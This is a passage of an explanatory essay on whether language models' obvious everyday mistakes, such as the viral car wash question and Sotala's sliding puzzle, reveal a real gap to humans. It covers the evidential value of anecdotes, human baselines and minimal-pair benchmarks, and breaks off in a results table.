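# Do the obvious mistakes of language models show a real gap to humans?

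## The dispute over obvious chatbot mistakes

In July 2024 one of the best chatbots then available wrongly said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, included this mistake in a short social-media post, *Jagged Intelligence* (2024). He also reported that one chatbot made nonsensical moves at tic-tac-toe and that ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Karpathy found these mistakes strange because the best systems could already solve complex mathematics problems.

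Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They have become far more capable since 2024, and some now help with research mathematics. Users still post mistakes that look absurd, such as a chatbot's advice to walk to a nearby car wash, which would leave the car at home. People who follow AI draw very different conclusions from these mistakes.

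An *everyday non-trivial task* is one that most adults can do without special training but that takes more than recalling a fact, such as planning an errand or reading a clock. An *obvious mistake* is an error that most people would immediately recognise as wrong when shown it, though they might still make it themselves. For example, people sometimes drive off with a coffee cup on the roof of the car, even though they know it will fall off.

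### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text. The training program gives the model a passage, and the model outputs a probability for each word in its vocabulary being the next word. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A well-trained model should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.

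This produces fluent text but not yet a useful assistant, so developers train the model further. Workers compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best one, and the developers train the model on those choices. Mathematics and code allow another method, because a program can check the result. The model writes out a long attempt, the program grades the final answer, and the developers use that grade as a training signal for all the steps that led to the answer. *Reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are trained this way and write intermediate steps before they answer.

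Chatbot mistakes also depend partly on chance. Chatbot software normally picks each word at random, using the model's probabilities as the odds. Because of this *sampling*, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. A screenshot of a mistake shows only one run, and often doesn't show whether the model wrote any intermediate steps.

### A missing ability

Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the mistakes reveal something important. In her essay, she acknowledges that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that language captures an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. But she calls the failures "unhumanlike" and says they have persisted as the systems have progressed. A model may answer a question perfectly and then struggle with a rewording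 that means the same thing to a person. It may summarise a real book accurately and then, just as confidently, summarise a book that doesn't exist.

One of Mitchell's examples is a school word problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, though five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many does he have? The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A solver who subtracts the five has done arithmetic on the numbers but lost track of what they count. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks like the one about size to ordinary word problems, and Mitchell treats the trouble models have with them as typical.

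*Jaggedness* is the general pattern in which a model does hard tasks well but fails some that people find easy. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence", though Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, and his co-authors had already written about a "jagged frontier" in 2023. Mitchell thinks the pattern matters because human skills tend to occur together. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly tell which of two decimals is larger, so an employer who has seen the calculus needn't check the decimals. A model that can do calculus may still get the decimals wrong, so the employer should check both.

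Mitchell traces the jaggedness to how models learn. People have bodies, go looking for information, intervene in the world and care about the consequences of what they do. A model trained to predict the next word has no body and no desires of its own, and she concludes that any internal picture of the world it may have is not like ours. This last step is the weakest part of her case, because a bizarre error alone doesn't show that the model's picture of the world is bizarre. The model could have a decent picture that it failed to use on that occasion, or later training could have introduced a bad habit.

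For support she quotes Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they do much worse than people on cases unlike the ones they were trained on. In his programming example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the next fix brings back the first, and the two can go on alternating.

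Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so. He also said that a fifteen-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of the text that a model has, knows much less but "would not make mistakes that our AIs make".

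Sutskever only partly supports Mitchell's position, though. In 2023 he argued that a network trained to predict the next word learns about the world and the people in it, which is roughly what she doubts. In the interview with Patel he said that the generalisation problem can probably be solved, since people show that better learning is possible. He also suggested a more mundane contributing cause, which is that companies take inspiration for their training exercises from the tests on which they want their models to do well. That would help explain why models score highly on tests but make clumsy mistakes in everyday use, and it seems easier to fix than the lack of a body.

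### People err too

Others reply that these are anecdotes, and that hardly anybody has asked how people would do. *Studies of Human Error Rate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the human comparison in AI debates is "too often absent (or assumed ideal)". It recommends Raymond Panko's compilation of dozens of studies on how often people make mistakes in simple but nontrivial mental tasks, which are similar to the everyday tasks discussed here.

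The post argues against inferences like Mitchell's by reductio. If an occasional absurd error showed that a system doesn't understand addition, then people wouldn't understand addition either, since they also make such errors, even when they check their work. Nobody believes that, so an occasional absurd error doesn't show a lack of understanding. This argument seems right against someone who infers a missing ability from the mere fact of error, but it is much weaker against someone who, like Mitchell, points to which errors occur.

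Defenders of language models also complain that sceptics keep changing which mistakes they cite. Sceptics once cited failures at basic arithmetic as a difference in kind from people. When models began to multiply long numbers exactly, sceptics moved on to invented facts and stray slips. The defenders add that lists of silly mistakes go out of date, sometimes within a day, because the next model gets the listed questions right. Sceptics suspect that developers simply train on the published examples.

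Some defenders of the models go further, claiming in forum arguments that a well-prompted model answers nine in ten queries better than 99 percent of people would, and that people who dwell on the mistakes can't bear to see humans lose first place. They offer no measurements to support the figures, which are best read as rhetoric. The comparison is also mostly about knowledge. No living person knows as much about as many subjects as a leading model does, but people don't need such broad knowledge to do simple tasks like reading a clock.

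Users who reply to such claims tend to grant the models' breadth and speed, but report that strong visual models regularly fail simple tasks that any child could solve. Programmers say the models write code that looks skilled on small jobs but needs close expert supervision on serious ones. These reports are anecdotes too, but the ones about vision concern a specific class of task, which researchers could test.

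### Text-trained systems and other kinds of input

The reports about vision suggest a different diagnosis, that the trouble lies in getting the problem into the model. A *modality* is a form in which information comes in or goes out, such as text, images, sound or actions on a screen. LLMs learn most of what they know from text.

Much of this argument has centred on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. A solver looks at a few worked examples, finds the rule that turns one grid into the next and applies it to a new grid. Most children can do this. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) points out that anyone who gives such a puzzle to a text-only language model has to strip out the visual clues. A person sees a cross in the middle of a grid at once. When the grid is written as rows of digits, the model has to match the positions of certain digits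 across lines far apart in the text to find the cross.

The blogger anokas made a similar observation about OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (December 2024). The model appeared to fail some puzzles because of the data format rather than the puzzle itself. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made this idea a formal hypothesis in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*. They propose that models do worse than people on these puzzles mainly because of weak visual perception, whereas researchers commonly blame weak reasoning. If they are right, a model's failure on such a puzzle is poor evidence about its reasoning.

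This account is hard to apply generally because many of the best-known mistakes, including the two decimals, the kiwis and the car wash, involve only text. A defender could extend it in two ways. First, models receive text in chunks that are often several letters long, so counting the r's in "barrier" is partly a problem of perception. Second, a question about an errand concerns a physical situation that the model has mostly encountered through text. The first argument is fairly convincing. The second is close to Mitchell's point about bodies and experience, so anyone who relies on it more or less agrees with her.

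Whether the input causes the mistakes is also a separate question from whether they will continue. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gave reasons to expect AI capabilities to stay extremely uneven. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) also expects this unevenness to remain a big part of AI. Karpathy has since offered a mechanism that would help explain it, which The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes. Training by automatic grading works where a program can tell right from wrong, as in mathematics and code, so those areas improve most. Writing and consulting have no such clear measure, and a lot of everyday advice probably doesn't either.

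### Three questions in one

"Is there a gap?" can mean at least three things: whether models make mistakes more often than people, whether they make different kinds of mistakes, and whether the difference is shrinking. People in this dispute often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

Suppose a person and a model each answer the same 100 everyday questions, and each gets five wrong. Both have an *error rate*, or share of failed attempts, of 5 percent. But their *error profiles*, meaning which questions each got wrong and what wrong answers they gave, could be quite different. The person's five errors might all be slips in long sums near the end of the session, while the model's are scattered and include advice to leave the car at home when going to wash it. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) bases its whole case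 on error profiles. It argues that AI errors stand out for their weirdness, not their frequency or severity. Human errors cluster at the edge of what someone knows, get worse with fatigue and often come with an admission of ignorance, so other people can guess where to look for them. LLM errors, according to the paper, turn up almost anywhere and are stated confidently.

Comparing the error rates of models and people requires a stated set of tasks, because the choice of tasks affects the result. People will do better on questions collected because models fail them, just as a collection of nine-digit multiplications would make models look better. The comparison also requires a *human baseline*, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions, not a reader's confidence that he would have answered correctly.

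Whether the gap is shrinking is also ambiguous. Models could make fewer everyday mistakes each year while improving even faster at mathematics. The gap to humans would then be shrinking while the models' abilities became more jagged.

Not everyone in the dispute has spelled out what they expect on each question, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

| View | Do models err more often? | Do they err differently? | Is the difference shrinking? |
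| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ability is missing | Yes on reworded or unfamiliar items, even where familiar ones go well | Yes: details a person would ignore upset the answer, and success on one task predicts little about similar ones | Published failures disappear, but fresh items keep exposing new ones |
| People err too | No, or not by much, once real people answer the same items | Less than it seems: many oddities have a counterpart in human psychology | Yes, and quickly |
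| The input is the trouble | Yes with images, space and action; much less when the same problem suits text | Yes, but the errors begin in misreading the input | Unevenly, and perhaps not at all where no program can grade the answers |

The forecast about fresh items is the hardest to hold anyone to. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala (2025) says that later models' success on his own list of failures would not change his mind. His position is more reasonable if developers train on published lists, but it means that people who believe models lack an ability need tests that nobody has seen before.

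Mistakes caused by rewording a question are easier to check, as long as people also answer the reworded versions. Schneier and Sanders point out that the phrasing of an opinion poll can drastically change people's answers. So when a model changes its answer after a rewording, this shows a missing ability only if people don't change theirs.

For picture puzzles, an experimenter can replace the picture with an accurate description in words. If the mistakes go away, the model was misperceiving the picture. If they remain, weak reasoning is the more likely explanation, but an accurate but bad description could also cause them. For example, a grid written out as digits is accurate, but *Beating ARC the hard way* gives good reason to think it is a bad description.

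## What a single reported mistake can show

Most of the evidence in this dispute consists of case reports, in which someone gives a model a task, the model gets it wrong, and they post what happened. Kaj Sotala's 2025 list is one of the more careful collections. He names the models he used for most items and builds an explicit argument on their failures.

### Sotala's list

The first item in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* is a sliding puzzle. Six named pieces sit on a three-by-three grid, leaving three squares empty. A piece can move horizontally or vertically into an adjacent empty square. Sotala asked five models for the smallest number of moves needed to get from one arrangement to another: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

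All five models broke the rules. Claude's seventh move put a piece called Snake in an occupied square. Snake was missing from the next diagram, and when it reappeared, a piece called Star was missing, although Claude's written reasoning described several rounds of double-checking. The other four models each moved a piece diagonally at least once. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move answer and described it as "carefully reasoned and optimized".

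The right answer is 15. Even with nothing in their way, Sun, Snake and Star would each have to travel two squares, and Leaf, Bell and Flower three each. That adds up to 15, so no solution can be shorter, and an online solver found one of that length. Finding it by hand is harder, and a reader who tried it in text alone also kept making mistakes.

Sotala quotes another player, who repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy in a single chat, while urging the model to try something new. The strategy was a fork, which creates two threats at once when the opponent can block only one. In the last game, o1 defended properly. The player then set up another fork to see what would happen, and o1 conceded when it was one move away from winning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as badly in a shorter trial.

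Other examples come from fiction that Sotala wrote with Claude. In one scene, a character leaves her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, and Claude later has her touch the object in her pocket. Another story has a young main character on a planet where most people are hundreds of years old. Claude kept giving this character "decades" or "centuries" of experience, in one case only about 1,000 tokens (word-sized chunks of text) after the story mentioned the character's age.

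Sotala doesn't claim that language models can't do these things. He is certain that a bit of training on any of them would fix it. His argument goes like this:

1. Given everything else these models can do, you would expect them to manage these tasks, many of which an elementary-school pupil could do.
2. They fail, so what they learned from the rest of their training didn't carry over.
3. A general intelligence has to cope with situations that its training didn't cover.
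4. So this kind of system probably needs a new breakthrough before it becomes generally intelligent.

He calls later success on the list "zero evidence" that a model can become generally intelligent.

### What would count against the argument

That last claim looks like a way of making the argument immune to evidence. By the ordinary rules of probability, if failing a test makes a hypothesis more likely, passing the test has to make it less likely. Let H be the hypothesis that models generalise badly. Before the test,

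P(H) = P(H | fail) × P(fail) + P(H | pass) × P(pass).

The current probability of H is an average of the two probabilities it could have after the test, so if a failure would raise it, a pass must lower it. Sotala therefore can't treat a failure on a fresh puzzle as strong evidence and a pass on an equally fresh puzzle as no evidence.

He is mostly right about published puzzles, though. Once developers may have trained a model on a puzzle, it will probably pass whether it generalises well or badly, so you learn very little from a pass. The blogger Scott Alexander, who expects bigger models to stop making these mistakes, concedes something similar in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022). His example is ELIZA, a primitive chatbot that starts the conversation over if you type "Hello" in the middle of it. A second version could fix that and still have nothing like human intelligence.

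Someone could test Sotala's argument by writing several hundred everyday tasks, checking that people find them easy, keeping them private, and giving them to each new generation of models. A steep drop in the failure rate would be evidence against step 2. Sotala accepts a similar test, saying he would change his view if making models larger again improved their generalisation at the rate it used to. He was also initially about 70 percent confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, but he lowered that to at most 30 percent after a discussion with readers.

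He also predicted that models would keep improving at benchmarks and at problems that a program can check, but would produce few novel results and generalise poorly elsewhere. The prediction about novel results looks much weaker now that models help with research mathematics, although mathematics is a field where programs can check much of the work.

A tester who keeps inventing new tasks until a model fails will eventually succeed, unless the model never fails. This takes about 20 tries on average if the model fails one new task in 20, and about 2,000 if it fails one in 2,000. Either search ends with a single transcript of a failure, and the two transcripts could look exactly the same. Readers can tell the two models apart only if they know the number of tries, which people rarely report.

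### How mistakes reach an audience

An anecdote can show that a failure is possible, which is sometimes enough. One illegal move refutes the claim that a model never makes them, and that should matter to anyone who plans to let a model work unsupervised. But we can't tell from an anecdote how often the failure happens, or whether people fail at the same task.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that users ask a chatbot 100 million questions a day and it makes an obvious mistake on 1 in 10,000 of them. That gives 10,000 mistakes a day. If users post only one in a hundred, there are 100 new screenshots daily, which is more than most people would look at. If the developer then improves the chatbot so that it makes obvious mistakes a hundred times less often, it still makes 100 a day. The funniest of these can still go viral, so someone who follows AI through screenshots would hardly notice the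 improvement.

Researchers also select their examples, and some say so. In 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, published *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It reports 157 test runs of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. They designed the questions to be hard for such systems and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every question the game answered reasonably, without recording how many. Of the 157 runs on GPT-3, they judged 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed, and they called these numbers "essentially meaningless".

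They were right about that. The game had failed on all the questions they kept, yet GPT-3 succeeded on nearly half the runs. Part of the difference probably comes from the game's software, which its makers had tuned for adventure stories, and part is probably luck. Questions chosen because they went wrong once tend to go better the second time, even if the model hasn't changed.

The choice of examples can also make models look better than they are. To show how much GPT-3 had improved by 2022, Alexander reran six prompts that it had failed in 2020, and it got four right. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only old failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. They reran the whole set, 80 examples after removing duplicates, and found that the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 percent. The newer version failed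 one question that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three more join, it answered five instead of seven.

Enthusiasts also share outputs selectively. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum post from the same period, warns that people rerun a prompt until they get a good answer, share the interesting transcripts, and then upvote each other's best finds. A commenter replies that critics like sharing bad samples even more. Both claims seem true, but the two biases don't cancel out to give anything like a fair sample.

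### Showing presence and showing absence

Even when nobody cherry-picked a failure, it isn't obvious what it shows about the model. Gwern Branwen's essay *GPT 3* (2020) argues that right and wrong answers aren't equally informative, in a section headed "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence".

A right answer to an open question is hard to produce by accident, because almost every possible string of words is wrong. A wrong answer could have many causes. The prompt may be unclear or contain too few examples, the random choice of words may have gone badly, or the model may have had no room to write out intermediate steps. Branwen compares this to an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose. A psychologist doesn't learn much about a child's intelligence from a test if the child has taken a dislike to him. Survey researchers have a similar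 problem, since some respondents say yes when asked whether they have had a fatal heart attack.

Sometimes an apparent mistake comes from the wording of the question. When a model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", Marcus counted it as an error. Alexander got the same completion from a later model and defended it, because Americans don't normally tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he rewrote the prompt to ask for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered "English".

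When Sotala began instead by asking Claude how to approach sliding puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the same arrangement as before, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. By Branwen's standard, this shows that Claude had the relevant knowledge. Sotala counts the need for a nudge as the failure itself, and the two could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact about the puzzle.

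Branwen accepts that some failures count against a model, but he wants critics to rule out the usual other explanations before they conclude that it can't do something. If his rule had no limit, no failure could ever count, because there is always another prompt that nobody has tried. That would be as bad as treating every success as the result of special training. He reports one case with good evidence that a model lacks an ability. He gave GPT-3 examples of a parity task, which means working out whether a count is odd or even, and looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. This is much better evidence than a handful of wrong answers, because bad luck in the choice of words can't explain it.

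Branwen's rule works best when there are many ways to be wrong. If a question has only two possible answers, such as walking or driving, one right answer in ten runs doesn't show that the model can solve it. A model that picks at random will be right at least once in ten runs with probability 1 − (1/2)^10, or about 99.9 percent.

A right answer can also come from the wrong process. Someone had written a prompt that seemed to get GPT-3 to recognise nonsense questions and reply "Yo be real" to them. Davis checked this by asking meaningful questions as well, with a version of the prompt that also allowed "I don't know". GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to the meaningful questions, and "I don't know" to many quite easy ones, so its replies to nonsense alone would have made it seem better at recognising nonsense than it was.

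### Turning an anecdote into evidence

Anecdotes are still useful for suggesting what to test. The item in the jacket pocket, for example, suggests testing whether Claude has a real problem with objects that characters leave behind, which would require new variants of the scene with other objects and places. Alexander did a small version of this when he retested Marcus's examples. He tried a similar question of his own alongside each original, in case OpenAI had corrected the published one by hand, and found no sign of such corrections.

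Writing each scene twice would help, once with the character leaving the jacket in the closet and once with her putting it on. The two scenes would form a *minimal pair*, two versions of a question that differ in one fact that reverses the right answer. Without the second version, a model could pass by never writing that a character touches something in a pocket.

Each version of a prompt needs repeated runs, because a single mistake may be due to chance. Marcus and Davis ran most of their prompts at two settings, one with randomness turned off and one with it on. One prompt described an eight-year-old whose mother was in Barcelona at the birth while the father was in Tokyo. GPT-3 correctly placed the birth in Barcelona with randomness off, but in Tokyo with it on. In another prompt, someone added a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the drinker died at one setting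 and fell ill at the other, so that mistake looks less like chance.

A comparison with humans also requires people to do the same task, a step that case reports often skip. *Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild*, a 2026 report on recurring mistakes by one of Anthropic's models, says that a good high school student would spot the errors immediately and wouldn't make them. To find out whether students avoid these errors, you would have to give some students the same work.

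Sotala gives an example from his own life that counts against his argument. During a power cut, he once thought he would just play a video game until the electricity came back, and he says some of Claude's slips in fiction feel a lot like that. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current ai progress models*, an October 2025 post that cites his list as a sign of a missing ability, also grants that people confuse their current situation with old patterns. Its author thinks models have only the patterns. That may be right, but a list of models' slips can't show it without a comparable list of people's.

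Finally, a failure count needs to come with the total number of attempts, including the unremarkable ones. It's best to fix this number before starting. A tester who hasn't done so can at least disclose what is missing, as Davis does in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022). He describes the results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says he left out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 got the answer right.

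Estimating an error rate often takes many runs. If you run one prompt once, without any selection, and the model fails, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate on that prompt goes from 2.5 percent to 100 percent. If it succeeds 300 times in a row, the error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. You would need about 30,000 runs without a mistake to be equally confident that the error rate is below the invented chatbot's 1 in 10,000.

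## The car wash question put to people and to models

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread on social media. A user tells a chatbot that they want to wash their car and that the car wash is 50 metres away, and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The user should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but many chatbots told them to walk.

Nobody seems to know who asked the question first. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a Mastodon post of 15 February, in which all four chatbots recommended walking. But *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026) had already reported on 13 February that a screenshot on X had gone viral around the world. It showed ChatGPT recommending walking, partly because the drive might get the car dirty. A Taiwanese influencer tried the question and got the same advice from ChatGPT, but Gemini recommended driving,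 with a joke about whether the plan was to wash the car by telekinesis. Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi* describes a 100-metre version that users were trying on half a dozen chatbots, and Gemini did best there too.

### 53 models and 10,000 people

The first large count came from Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that Opper sent the 50-metre question to 53 models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. Asked once each, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk".

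Opper then ran the question ten more times on each model. Five models were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were sometimes right, and 33 were never right.

Wunderlich writes that the results got worse with repetition, but only because he applied a stricter standard. His scores add up to 106 right answers in 530 runs, or 20 percent, compared with 21 percent in the single run. The repetition did expose some lucky guesses, though. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. All ten of its later answers gave the same argument but recommended walking.

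Ten runs also aren't enough to show that a model never answers correctly. A model that is right one time in five would still get all ten wrong about 11 percent of the time.

People had said that humans would fail the question too, so Opper asked Rapidata, a company that collects answers from the public, to put it to 10,000 people with the same two options. Among them, 71.5 percent chose to drive. This was far above the models' average and about the same as GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. Seven models beat the human figure and 46 fell below it, although the second number is 48 in Wunderlich's text.

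Opper sells tools for supplying models with context, and its article ends by arguing that models need better context to be reliable. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the article's stronger claims, such as that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. The interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and Opper published the full data.

### Did the people read the question?

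Many readers doubted that nearly three in ten people would leave the car at home. With 10,000 respondents, the sampling error is less than one percentage point, so the main doubts are about who answered and how carefully. By one account, Rapidata's respondents answer short surveys inside mobile apps instead of watching an advertisement, and they gain nothing from a right answer, so some of them surely tapped any answer to get back to the app.

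If everyone who read the question chose to drive, random tapping would have to account for all of the 28.5 percent who chose "walk". Only half of the random tappers would land on "walk", so 57 percent of all respondents would have to have tapped at random. It seems more likely that a smaller group skimmed the question, noticed the short distance and picked the option that usually goes with it. If so, they made much the same mistake as the models, though most of them would probably notice it in time if it were their own car.

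Other critics blame the wording. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, one defender of the models calls the question a "stupid and unclear example". The question leaves out where the car is. We normally assume people have a reason for asking a question, and hardly anyone needs advice on how to get a car to a car wash. A cooperative listener might therefore guess the car is already there, in which case walking is fine.

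Ambiguity about where the car is could account for some of the human answers. It explains the models' answers less well, because Wunderlich reports that the reasons they gave were about the short distance, the fuel and the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 is a partial exception, since it advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. A model's stated reason isn't always what produced its answer. Still, if ambiguity were the main problem, you would expect more of the models to mention the car's location.

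The right answers are hard to interpret too. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right ten times out of ten, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. The small model may be better at reasoning about this kind of question, or it may just tend to recommend driving.

### Why a right answer can mislead

Li and colleagues start from the problem that a model may answer "drive" because it has taken into account that the car must come along, or because it has learned to treat driving as the safe answer to any question about walking or driving. To tell these apart, you can ask whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. Only the first kind of model will switch to "walk".

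The two questions form a minimal pair. In the *Active* version, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting option. In the *Removed* version, the constraint no longer applies, so the tempting option is right.

Li and colleagues then measure how often a model picks the constrained option, which is driving in this example. Let pA be the share of runs in which it does so in the Active version, and pR the share in the Removed version. *Selectivity* is the difference:

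S = pA − pR

A perfect model always answers "drive" when the car has to be there and never otherwise, so it scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always answers "walk" or chooses by coin flip also scores 0.

You can turn selectivity into an ordinary accuracy score by averaging the accuracy on the two versions:

balanced accuracy = (pA + (1 − pR)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

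In the main test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18. Its selectivity was therefore 0.82 and its balanced accuracy 0.91. A test with only the Active questions would have given it a perfect score.

By the same definitions, the one-sided score exceeds balanced accuracy by half of pR − (1 − pA), where pR is the rate at which the model applies constraints that aren't there and 1 − pA is the rate at which it misses constraints that are. For Opus 4.6, the error is half of 0.18 − 0, or 0.09.

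### How distance moves the answer

For their most precise test, Li and colleagues used seven *open-weight* models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the models' internal numbers. This let the researchers read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly. Their score was the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus the logarithm of the probability of "drive", so a positive score means that the model gave "walk" the higher probability.

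Researchers asked about a car wash and a coffee shop, each at the same 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. The right answer depends on the distance for the coffee shop but not for the car wash, where you need to bring the car. If a model treated that need as decisive, its car wash scores would be negative at every distance, and a graph of them could be a flat line.

In all seven models, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve but sat lower, and no model produced a flat line. The correlations between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97.

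Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash at 10 metres. The need to bring the car weakened its preference for walking, but it still favoured walking to the car wash by odds of more than 100 to 1. Its preference for walking weakened further with distance, and it switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for coffee.

Five other models also preferred walking on all six wordings of the 100-metre question. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. But it barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, where its score was 0.9, so a small shift was enough to change its answer to driving. Li and colleagues conclude that it gets the right answer because its initial preference for walking is weaker, and that the need to bring the car affects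 its answer in the same way as it affects the other models' answers.

An important weakness of this test is that it makes the model answer immediately, without writing intermediate steps. GPT-OSS-120B did best on this test, but it was right in only one of ten runs when Opper asked for a choice and a reason. A model's immediate preference is therefore a poor guide to the answer a user will get.

Nobody has run the same test on people, either. More people may well say "drive" when the car wash is 5 kilometres away than when it is 50 metres away, in which case the human curve wouldn't be flat. A sloping curve also doesn't always lead to mistakes. When Li and colleagues varied how far someone had to take a heavy purchase home, the scores again changed with distance, but four of the six models they tested chose correctly at every distance.

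### Which constraints models miss

To test whether the problem goes beyond cars, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). It has 500 prompts, including 142 basic questions with an unstated constraint that applies. They ran 14 models ten times on each prompt and sorted the results by the type of constraint.

| Type of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
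| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre, so it isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence questions were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Scores also differed most on this type: Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4 percent, GPT-5.4 60.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1 percent. The average score over all 142 questions was 84.2 percent. The viral car wash question is a presence question, so it makes the models look worse at everyday advice than they are.

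Accuracy also depends on how strongly a detail suggests the wrong answer. Li and colleagues wrote 19 of the scenarios in three versions, for example with the car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70 percent with the strongest detail, 76 percent with the middle one and 84 percent with the weakest.

HOB can't measure selectivity properly because its Removed versions change too much besides the constraint. The two versions in a pair differ in length by ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked met their later standard for a minimal pair. HOB also has no human baseline.

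Grading was another problem. HOB uses a language model to grade free-form answers and includes the constraint in its instructions. In a separate check, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When the instructions included the constraint from the Active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong, a mistake much like the one it was supposed to detect. When the instructions left out the constraint, it graded all 480 answers in the check correctly. A poorly instructed grader can therefore make a model seem far worse than it is.

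### A hundred pairs with human answers

CORE-100, the main test in the paper, fixes most of this. Li and colleagues wrote 141 candidate scenarios with help from Claude and gave them to a pool of 22 trained and paid raters. The versions of a scenario differ in one fact, such as whether an item is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. Five people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario was kept only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and two other people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed.

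One hundred scenarios passed. The researchers finalized this set before showing it to any model, and they fixed their main analysis in advance. In July 2026 they ran each of ten models seven times on each version. The models had to pick one of two options, so no judge was needed to score the answers.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
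| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
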